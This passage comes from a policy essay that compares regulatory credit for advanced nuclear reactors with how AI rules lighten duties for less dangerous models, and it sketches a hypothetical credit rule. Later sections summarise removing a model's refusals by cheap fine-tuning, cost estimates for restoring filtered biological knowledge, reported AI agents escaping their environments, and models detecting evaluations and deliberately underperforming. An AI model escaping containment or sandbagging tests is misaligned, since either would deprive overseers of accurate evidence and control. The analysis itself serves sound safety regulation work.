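| Natrium permit | About 24,000 | $7.6 million |
| BWRX-300 permit, latest estimate | 16,500 | $5.2 million |
| Hermes 2 permit | About 5,700 | $1.8 million |

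Contractors add as much as $4 million per permit. Since October 2025, developers of advanced reactors have paid a reduced rate of $148 an hour for certain work, so actual bills for the latest reviews should be lower.

The fees are a small part of what a developer spends. NuScale's first review took more than 250,000 staff hours and cost the company about $70 million in fees, according to Reuters Events' *NRC fees stifle innovation, say operators, analysts*. NuScale estimated its own effort at over $500 million and two million labour hours. It later told the NRC in a letter that preparing the application and the review together cost half a billion dollars. By that figure, fees were about 14% of the total, and most of the money went on producing the evidence. An hourly rate cut as deep as the recent one would have saved NuScale roughly 7% of the total.

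### What the credit is worth

Developers give few figures for their savings from regulatory credit. A source quoted in Canary Media's *A small modular nuclear reactor just got US approval* said that designs like NuScale's need 80% less civil engineering work than a traditional plant. If that compares whole plants, the civil work per megawatt would fall by only roughly half, because six of NuScale's larger modules produce 462 MW, about 41% of an AP1000's output. The source partly attributed the reduction to factory manufacturing, so the figure does not isolate the value of dropping safety-grade equipment. The same article reports that NuScale's cost targets had risen anyway.

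The value of lighter staffing is easier to estimate. One guard or operator post that someone must fill around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time people. If each costs the owner $200,000 a year, the post costs $1 million. For plants that run 90% of the time, the cost per unit of electricity is:

300 MW plant: $1,000,000 / (300 × 8,760 × 0.9) ≈ $0.42 per MWh

1.5 MW plant: $1,000,000 / (1.5 × 8,760 × 0.9) ≈ $85 per MWh

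The cost of a single post barely affects the economics of a BWRX-300 but could make a reactor as small as the original Aurora uneconomic. This helps explain why Oklo asked for so much relief at once. Review fees are also small compared with running costs, since five such posts cost about as much in one year as the NRC's work on the BWRX-300 permit.

The value of a smaller emergency zone is harder to price, because it comes mainly from opening up sites near factories and towns. Here too, review fees were a smaller obstacle for NuScale than the long delay. The NRC had spent 3,000 staff hours on the planning method by June 2022, which would cost about $0.9 million at $300 an hour.

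### Simple hardware, simple physics and a short safety case

Simple hardware does not guarantee simple physics or a short safety case, though developers tend to argue as if it did. Hardware is simple if few parts have to act in an accident, and the physics is simple if a few well-understood effects determine the outcome. A safety case is short if a reviewer can check it without working through many linked calculations.

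NuScale's first design is the clearest counterexample. Its application had more than 12,000 pages and 14 topical reports, and the company supplied over two million further pages for audits. NRC's *Lessons Learned from the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Staff's Review* (2022) gives part of the reason. Reviewers normally assess a plant's electrical systems in a separate chapter. Because NuScale claimed that its plant needed no safety-grade power, they could not finish that chapter until they had finished the ones on safety systems, controls, transients and severe accidents. Without the equipment, the safety case depended more on the rest of the analysis. The staff tracked 29 "highly challenging issues" during the review.

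The safety case for Hermes was fairly short, even though the reactor's physics is not simple. Its salt, floating pebbles and tritium involve a lot of unfamiliar chemistry, but its large dose margins let Kairos postpone addressing much of it.

A short formula roughly describes how heat leaves the Xe-100's core, but the proof depends on years of fuel tests and on how well irradiated graphite conducts heat. The Aurora had simple hardware, but its application was short partly because Oklo had left out evidence.

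### Why recent reviews have been faster

The NRC's familiarity with a design explains the shorter reviews better than simplicity does. Hermes 2 is the best test because it is more complicated than Hermes, with two reactors, an extra salt loop and a turbine, yet its review took 10 months instead of 18. NRC's *Hermes 2 Construction Permit Application Review Schedule and Resource Estimate* (2023) says that the staff planned to reuse as much of the first review as possible. NuScale's second design also has more power than its first and extra equipment to deal with boron, but the NRC reviewed it in 22 months, about half the time the first one took. The staff still had many questions: IEER (2023), a research group critical of nuclear power, counted 99 "significant" observations in their letter on the company's draft documents.

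A reactor's size explains little about how its review went. The reviews of Hermes and Natrium each took 18 months, although Natrium will produce 24 times as much heat. The BWRX-300 is slightly more powerful than Natrium and had a shorter review than either. The NRC refused to license the Aurora, the smallest of the four.

The NRC credited discussions with Kairos since March 2018 for its decision to shorten the planned review to 21 months. But NuScale's review took 41 months, even though the company had been in similar talks since April 2008, as McGough (2014) told Congress on its behalf. NuScale had also paid more than $11 million for 43,000 hours of NRC staff time before it applied, according to Atomic Insights' *History Made as NuScale Files First SMR Application With U.S. Nuke Regulators*. One reason the review took so long is that the design was still changing. In the early meetings,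 NuScale's description of its emergency valves did not include the blocking device that later needed redesign and more tests.

Early work also lowers the NRC's totals, which exclude it. The 27,000-hour estimate also appears to exclude 13 topical reports for Natrium that the staff were reviewing alongside the application. If each report took 1,000 hours, a third of what NuScale's planning method had needed, they would increase the hours in the table by more than half.

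An average design certification took 6 to 11 times as many staff hours as the NRC expects to spend on the Xe-100 or BWRX-300 permit. A difference that large suggests the staff are doing less work at this stage, when the designs are only partial, and not just working faster. However, NuScale's second design was complete, and the NRC still approved it in 22 months. The operating licence reviews will show how much work the NRC has saved and how much it has postponed.

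**Deadlines.** Executive Order 14300 cannot explain the fast reviews of Hermes and Hermes 2, which ended before the order was issued in May 2025. Natrium's schedule gives a rough measure of the order's effect. In February 2025, the NRC moved its target for finishing the review from August 2026 to June 2026. Less than six weeks after the order, the NRC (2025) announced a new target of December 2025, and the staff finished in November. About two of the nine months saved therefore came before the order and seven after it.

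Finan attributes the later change to the order, but says that parallel reviews made it possible. Managers, lawyers and the ACRS would work at the same time rather than one after another, which cut the planned final stage from nine months to four. The NRC (2026) also tied the Xe-100's timetable to the order's 18-month limit, but planned slightly more staff hours for the Xe-100 than for Natrium. The order seems to have shortened the schedule more than it reduced the planned work.

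For the BWRX-300, by contrast, the NRC cut its estimate of staff hours by a third during the review. Vivanco (2026), in *Clinch River Nuclear Site, Unit 1, Construction Permit Application Review Status*, attributes the cut to streamlined processes and frequent contact with the TVA. The project also had an early site permit, conventional fuel and a Canadian review to draw on.

These comparisons support familiarity and parallel work as explanations, and count against size and simple hardware as the main one. They cannot separate the effects of early talks, partial designs and the deadline on the Natrium, Xe-100 and BWRX-300 reviews, because each review involved all three.

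### Three views of how credit should work

The nuclear industry's main complaint is that credit comes late and costs too much. *Industry Finds NRC's New Reactor Reviews Inefficient*, from the trade association NEI, says that certification reviews became more than four times as expensive over 20 years, even though the newer designs were safer. NEI thinks NRC staff often ask for more than "reasonable assurance" of safety, which is the legal standard. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Enabling High Volume Licensing of Advanced Nuclear Energy* (2024) blames a licensing process designed decades ago around large, custom-built water-cooled plants.

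NuScale asked the NRC to define which accidents are "credible", so reviewers would spend less time on extremely rare ones. It also wanted NRC staff to rely more on later inspections and quality programmes, and less on design detail. The staff replied that one definition might not suit every technology, and that they had to reach a safety finding before certifying a design.

The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that supports nuclear power, wants the depth of review to match a project's likely effects. In its *Long Mott Environmental Assessment Marks Progress Toward Modernized NRC Environmental Reviews* (2026), Adam Stein praised the NRC for using a shorter environmental assessment at an existing industrial site and argued that such a review can still be rigorous.

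The Union of Concerned Scientists, by contrast, objects that the NRC is letting developers omit containment buildings and offsite emergency plans before comparable plants have operated long enough to show that the remaining protection works.

The ACRS generally supports credit for passive features if the evidence is good enough for the decision and other layers of protection remain. Nuclear News reported that the committee praised the BWRX-300's simplified design and said the application was complete enough for an efficient review. The committee still wanted tests at first startup. NuScale called the committee's work on its first design "unnecessarily broad and burdensome", but it was committee members who raised the boron problem.

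Some of these disagreements are about facts. NuScale's first review took 41 months and found real faults, though it may not have needed all that time. The cost complaint is also weaker for permits than it was for certifications. In 2021 NEI asked for reviews that take less than two years and cost less than $10 million. The BWRX-300 permit review met both targets and cost about $6.6 million including contractors, but the TVA still has to pay for an operating licence review. Another factual question is whether fuel particles and natural circulation perform as predicted in a complete plant. Operating data should eventually answer much of it.

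Better data would not settle how much to spend on protection against an error in the analysis. NEI wants review schedules to reflect the country's need for carbon-free energy, so it counts delay as a harm. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives more weight to the people who would live near a plant if the analysis were wrong. They also differ about who should carry the risk while the evidence is incomplete. Under the ACRS's approach, someone must still judge how much evidence is enough, and that judgement depends partly on how they weigh delaying a plant against licensing an unsafe one.

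## What a comparable AI regime could credit

AI rules already lighten some requirements for models that seem less dangerous, although nobody calls this credit. Most use the size of the training run or the company as a stand-in for evidence about safety. A few require the kind of evidence nuclear regulators want.

### The credit that AI rules already give

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning risks specific to the most capable models. The law presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶ and add a test of company size. The table shows the rules as of late 2026.

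| Rule | Test for lighter treatment | What becomes lighter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The model can do only a narrow set of tasks | The general-purpose duties do not apply |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ operations or fewer, or proof that the model is not among the most advanced | No systemic-risk duties, unless the Commission designates the model |
| EU Code of Practice, safety | The model is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted one | Outside evaluation, six-monthly reports, published summaries |
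| EU Code of Practice, security | The model is less capable than one that anyone can download | The Code's security measures |
| California's SB 53, and New York's RAISE Act from 2027 | 10²⁶ operations or fewer | The frontier duties do not apply |
| The same two laws | Annual revenue of $500 million or less | Most of the duties |
| Company policies | The model is below a capability threshold | Security and deployment safeguards |

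The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The National Law Review notes that a 2026 package of amendments postponed other parts of the Act but not these provisions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

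**Compute.** Training compute plays roughly the role that thermal power plays for a reactor. Developers can estimate it before they build anything, and it is hard to argue about. But a reactor's power largely determines its decay heat, while compute only correlates with what a model can do, and the correlation drifts. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. A capability that took 10²⁵ operations in 2023 would then take this many in 2026:

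10²⁵ / 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²³

That is far below the threshold, and bigger budgets are pushing more and more models above it. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have systemic-risk duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to updating the threshold in April 2026.

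A developer whose model is above the threshold can try to show that the duties that apply there should not apply to its model. This is the closest thing in AI law to an NRC exemption. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) put the burden of proof on the developer. It should supply benchmark results or forecasts and is "strongly advised" to describe the model's design and training. The duties continue while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts change, and the Commission can reverse its decision.

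The standard for this exemption moves, however, because the relevant capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". A model can therefore leave the group because competitors have overtaken it, even if it is no less dangerous than before, whereas reactor dose limits stay the same when somebody builds a more hazardous reactor.

**Comparison with an accepted model.** The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to demonstrate compliance. It lets them treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a particular risk if it passes three tests against a reference model:

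1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
3. No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

The developer must leave a margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the full assessment. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, described how this would work for Anthropic's models. The company would assess Opus, the largest, and apply similar safeguards to Sonnet and Haiku, which would then need little further work.

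This is sensible, and the NRC did something similar when it reused much of the Hermes review for Hermes 2. But the developer decides for itself whether a model passes the test. A model that was on sale before the Code was published can also serve as the reference without a full assessment, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The AP1000 review shows the risk of arguing from similarity, because the AP600 evidence did not cover one important effect in the larger plant.

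**Revenue.** The American laws give less weight to the model. Under California's SB 53, every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that most obligations apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators raised this figure from $100 million and dropped independent audits in response to the bill's opponents.

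New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has two tiers of duties, according to Davis Polk. The legislature wanted developers to take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks" (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). Yet it replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. If two companies released equally dangerous models, one earning $490 million would have far fewer duties than one earning $510 million. The revenue test may be a fair way to protect small companies, but it gives developers no credit for making their models safer.

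Developers' own policies come closer. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, describes how companies test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. As a model approaches a capability threshold, the company adds security measures and limits on deployment. A model well below the threshold needs fewer of these measures. The company chooses the threshold and usually decides whether the model has reached it.

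### What creditable reactor features had in common

The reactor cases suggest six conditions for credit.

- **A stated mechanism.** TerraPower could explain why Natrium's power should fall as the core heats up.
- **A bounded hazard.** Hermes is small enough that even an exaggerated release stays well within the siting limits.
- **Tests at a relevant scale.** Oregon State rebuilt its test facility to match the AP1000's more powerful core.
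- **Survival of component failure.** NuScale's first design did not need all five of its emergency valves to open.
- **Independent review.** It was ACRS members who raised the boron problem at NuScale.
- **Conditions of use.** The NRC's approval of NuScale's planning method covers only sites where expected earthquakes stay within the design's limits.

Few of the designs met all six when the NRC first gave them credit. For example, construction permits let developers postpone some of the tests. But the NRC refused to license Oklo's Aurora, which had the smallest hazard of all the reactors, because the company had not supplied the evidence.

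### Arguing that a model lacks a capability

Researchers have begun to write safety cases for AI. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments a developer can make into four groups: that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe. An inability argument is the closest to inherent safety, because the developer claims that the hazard is absent.

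Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out such an argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. It works in steps:

1. List the ways in which the model could contribute to serious harm.
2. For each one, choose test tasks that stand in for the real activity.
3. Decide how to run the tests, including the tools the model gets and the skill of the people using it.
4. Argue from poor results on the test tasks that the model would also fail at the real thing.

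The last step needs the most care. If a model fails a task 300 times in a row, evaluators can be 95% confident that it succeeds at most 1% of the time. But at a 1% success rate, somebody who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and repeated attempts take little effort. Evaluators therefore do better to test the model on easier tasks that the dangerous activity depends on. Consistent failure at those leaves a wider margin, much as Kairos's assumption of a very hot hypothetical accident did for Hermes.

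Failure also proves little if the evaluators did not try hard enough. Under the Code, developers should match the skills of people who might misuse the model, and evaluators should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code treats 20 working days as enough for most tests. Outside evaluators must take part unless the model is similarly safe to one already accepted or the developer can't find qualified people.

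A list of failed attempts, like a check valve's record of never sticking in tests, comes with no mechanism to explain it. Removing dangerous material from the training data provides one. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training models of 6.9 billion parameters on data filtered to remove material relevant to biological threats. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, but they could still use the information when it appeared in the prompt.

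The scale of that test matters. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token:

6 × 6.9 × 10⁹ × 3 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would finish in under nine hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost about $17. The attacker must also find the missing texts, which may be the harder part. The experiment is good evidence that filtering is a real mechanism, but it does not show what a well-funded attacker could do to a much larger model.

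### Three other candidates

**Narrow training.** The Commission's guidelines already credit narrow training. Under them, a model trained only to transcribe speech is not a general-purpose model, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. Narrow training limits the hazard to the model's task. A chess program, for example, was not trained on the material it would need to plan a cyberattack. The remaining hazard may not be small, since a narrow model that designs proteins could be dangerous in its own field.

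The credit should go only to models that were trained narrowly from the start. If a company tunes a general model to answer questions about tax, the model probably keeps most of its other abilities. Users would see the same product in both cases, so the regulator needs records of the training data as well as tests of the output.

**No ability to act on outside systems.** A model that can only return text to a person cannot itself send a payment or change the settings of a power grid. The strength of this claim depends on what enforces the limit. A computer with no network connection is much better evidence than a software setting, which one mistake can undo. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, pointed to cases that summer of AI agents escaping their environments. A regulator should therefore ask what happens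 if the first barrier fails, and whether there is a second one that works differently.

Isolation protects against a model that takes harmful actions by itself, but it does little against a user who asks for harmful instructions, because people can act on what they read. A developer could earn credit for isolation against the first risk but not the second.

**A verified component that limits outputs.** Suppose a model proposes settings for a pump in a chemical plant. A small separate program passes them on only if the pressure stays below 8 bar and changes by no more than 0.5 bar a minute. Engineers can prove mathematically that this program never passes a forbidden command, whatever the model proposes. Testing could not establish this, because it cannot cover every possible input.

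*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a much more ambitious version, which combines a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that proves the AI system meets the specification. The Code mentions such techniques as one possible safeguard. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) objected that proofs apply to symbols and that nobody has models of the physical world good enough to support strong guarantees about it.

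Both views allow credit for the pump controller, because its limits are simple numbers and engineers have measured the plant's strength. The proof would still be worthless if 8 bar were the wrong limit, or if the model could reach the pump by another route. A chatbot has no comparable list of forbidden outputs, since the same paragraph of chemistry can help a student or a poisoner.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

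Two products that Anthropic released in November 2026 show the difference between lacking a capability and having safeguards around it. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, and anyone can use it. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

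Fable's safeguards may work very well, but Anthropic could not use them in an inability argument, because the abilities they restrict are still in the model. In reactor terms, the two products have the same core and different containments. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the safeguards, so a regulator that credited them would also have to examine Anthropic's security.

The Commission's guidelines likewise do not let a developer use safeguards to argue that a model has no systemic risk. The developer can count them later, when it shows that it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This is close to nuclear practice, where a good cooling system counts within a reactor's safety analysis but does not exempt the reactor from it.

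The Code also prevents a developer from assessing only the safer product. Its definition of a model generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced ones with few or no safeguards. When a developer compares two models, though, it compares single versions. Mythos would not qualify as similarly safe to Fable if its lighter safeguards materially increased the cyber or biological risk. Nor would Fable automatically qualify as similarly safe to Mythos. Fable has stronger safeguards, but far more people can use it, and the Code's list of sources of risk includes the number of users and the way a company distributes a model.

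### What fine-tuning and open weights do

If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can run the model on their own computers or fine-tune it, which means changing it through further training. The candidate features differ greatly in how well they keep working when this happens.

| Feature | After fine-tuning | With open weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No dangerous capability | Holds up to the amount of retraining that evaluators tested | Holds until somebody spends more; nobody can recall the model |
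| Narrow training | Holds if the new task needs much that the model never learned | The same, but users choose the new tasks |
| No access to outside systems | Survives if the isolation is outside the model | Lost, because users can connect the model to anything |
| Verified limit on outputs | Survives, because the limit is a separate program | Lost, unless the equipment itself enforces the limit |
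| Refusals and filters | Trained refusals may disappear; separate filters remain | Users can remove both |

Refusals can be very cheap to remove. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) broke down the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20. That model is old, but the experiment shows why a regulator should treat a model trained to refuse differently from one that lacks the dangerous knowledge.

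The rules only partly deal with this. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the change significantly alters the model's abilities or risk. The suggested test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. An attack that removes refusals needs a tiny fraction of that. The original developer has to consider such attacks, because the Code requires safeguards that are robust against fine-tuning, taking into account how the company releases the model. California's compute threshold also counts later fine-tuning, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, but this affects only whether the law applies.

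The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the EU exempts developers of free and open-source models from certain documentation requirements, unless the model has systemic risk. The Code's exemption from security measures has a different rationale. A thief gains little by stealing a model if a better one is already free to download. That is a reasonable ground for requiring less security, but it is not evidence that either model is safe.

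### An example of a credit rule

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and removes from the training data the texts that would help someone make a biological weapon. It offers the model only through its own online service and wants to switch off the filter that screens biology questions, because the filter keeps blocking students and doctors. A regulator could use a rule like the following, which no government has adopted.

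| Part of the rule | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Feature | The model lacks specified knowledge and skills needed for biological weapons, even without safeguards |
| Evidence | Records of the data filtering; tests by outside evaluators, including fine-tuning and supplied documents |
| Duty lightened | No live filter on biology questions; no new outside evaluation of this risk for smaller versions |
| Conditions | Online service only; listed tools only; the filter stays installed and tested; new tests every year |
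| Events that withdraw the credit | Theft or publication of the weights; a new tool or major retraining; a failed test; a serious incident |

The evaluators give the new model 200 preliminary tasks that are easier than the real activity. They compare it with an older model that anyone can download and whose risk the regulator has already accepted. The older model solves 20% of the tasks. The new model passes if the evaluators are 95% confident that its true success rate is below 20%. If it solves 24 tasks (12%), it passes, because they can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 17%. If it solves 36 (18%), it fails even though it scored lower than the older model, because they can only be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 23%.

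**The fine-tuning budget.** The evaluators must also try to restore the missing abilities. The Code describes the outside attackers that companies should expect as roughly ten experienced people with up to €1 million. It has theft in mind, but the figure is a useful benchmark here. With the chip from the earlier example, $1 million buys 500,000 hours:

500,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or 2.4% of the original training

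The model has to pass the same test after that much retraining. The Commission's one-third threshold for modifiers would be 10²⁵ operations here, which would cost about $14 million. Modifications costing between $1 million and $14 million would therefore exceed what the evaluators had tested but fall below the Commission's threshold. That gap matters little while the developer controls the weights and approves every modification. If the developer published the weights, anyone with the money could make such modifications, so publication ends the credit.

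The test would need to be repeated every year, because a model that passes today could fail later without changing. If the effective training that $1 million buys triples each year as methods and chips improve, the tested budget has to rise from 2.4% to about 7% after one year and 22% after two.

**Keeping the filter ready.** The developer switches the filter off but keeps it in working order, much like the AP1000's important backup pumps. If the credit ends, the developer turns the filter back on that day and then has time to do the full assessment. The Code allows six months after a reference model loses its status, which would be too long without this backup.

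The credit is deliberately narrow, so the developer must still assess cyber risk, protect the weights and report incidents. A mistake about biology would therefore weaken only one protection, whereas a mistake in a reactor's source term can weaken several at once.

A model could also meet the rule and still help with a route to a weapon that is missing from the 200 tasks the evaluators chose. A second, independent team should look for missing routes before the regulator decides. Even then, the pass mark depends on the judgement that the older model's risk was acceptable.

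### Where the comparison with reactors fails

*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) draws on nuclear safety and other high-risk fields to argue that AI developers should have to show that their risks are below acceptable limits. This burden of proof carries over to AI fairly easily, but the measurements behind it do not.

**AI risk has no common unit like dose.** Nuclear analysts can express the effects of a broken pipe, an earthquake and a sodium fire in rem at the site boundary, then compare and combine them. The Code lets AI developers state risk as a score such as "moderate", a matrix or a range of probabilities. American law has a rough measure of severity: New York's definition of catastrophic risk, which follows California's, covers harm to more than 50 people, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. But a severity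 threshold does not measure how likely the harm is, or how much a particular safeguard reduces it. A regulator can still credit a feature against one named risk, as in the example, but has no good way to add up the credits.

**Capabilities are hard to measure.** A language model may do much better with a new prompt, more computing time or a different tool, whereas a new heating method doesn't lower the temperature at which fuel particles fail. Test results are therefore closer to a lower limit on what the model can do, but the safety case needs an upper limit. Margins and repeat tests help, but nobody knows how large the margin should be.

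**Behaviour may change under test.** The Code's definition of deception includes an AI model detecting an evaluation and underperforming. An electrically heated model of a reactor can mislead engineers, like any scale model, but its errors follow from known physics and do not depend on whether anyone is watching. Changes in behaviour under test do the most damage to arguments about what an AI model tends to do. They also weaken arguments that it is unable to do something, since deliberate failure looks like inability. Fine-tuning the model on the task can expose some deliberate failures, as can records of what the training data left out.

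**Systems change after approval.** A plant owner needs permission for significant changes to a reactor, and the reactor stays where it is. Developers often retrain and re-equip their models, and customers connect them to new tools. The Code requires a developer to update its risk assessment before releasing a change that materially undermines the previous assessment. This requirement works for a model the developer hosts, but not for copies on other people's computers.

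Some critics doubt that a model is the right thing to assess. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that harm depends on context which the model lacks. A request to write a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketer or a fraudster, so defences often belong elsewhere, such as in email systems. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, wanted developers to define the conditions in which a system will operate, because nobody can assess the risks of a general model across all its possible uses. Stewart (2023), in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, was sceptical of copying the international nuclear agency, but that is a different proposal from copying reactor licensing.

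The first two objections are strong against certifying a whole model as "safe", and the IAEA's specialists advised against similar claims about whole reactors. The objections are weaker against credit for a named hazard under stated conditions. The pump controller has a defined use, and a model that lacks a particular body of knowledge lacks it in every context until somebody supplies it.

Deliberate misuse is another difference. Much of the credit for reactors rests on the low frequency of accidents, but frequencies mean little when people are trying to cause harm and can repeat a successful method thousands of times. Part 53's security test fits misuse better because it assumes that the attack happens, however unlikely it is. An equivalent test for AI would assume that a determined user had got past the refusals and filters, and would credit only what still limits the harm.
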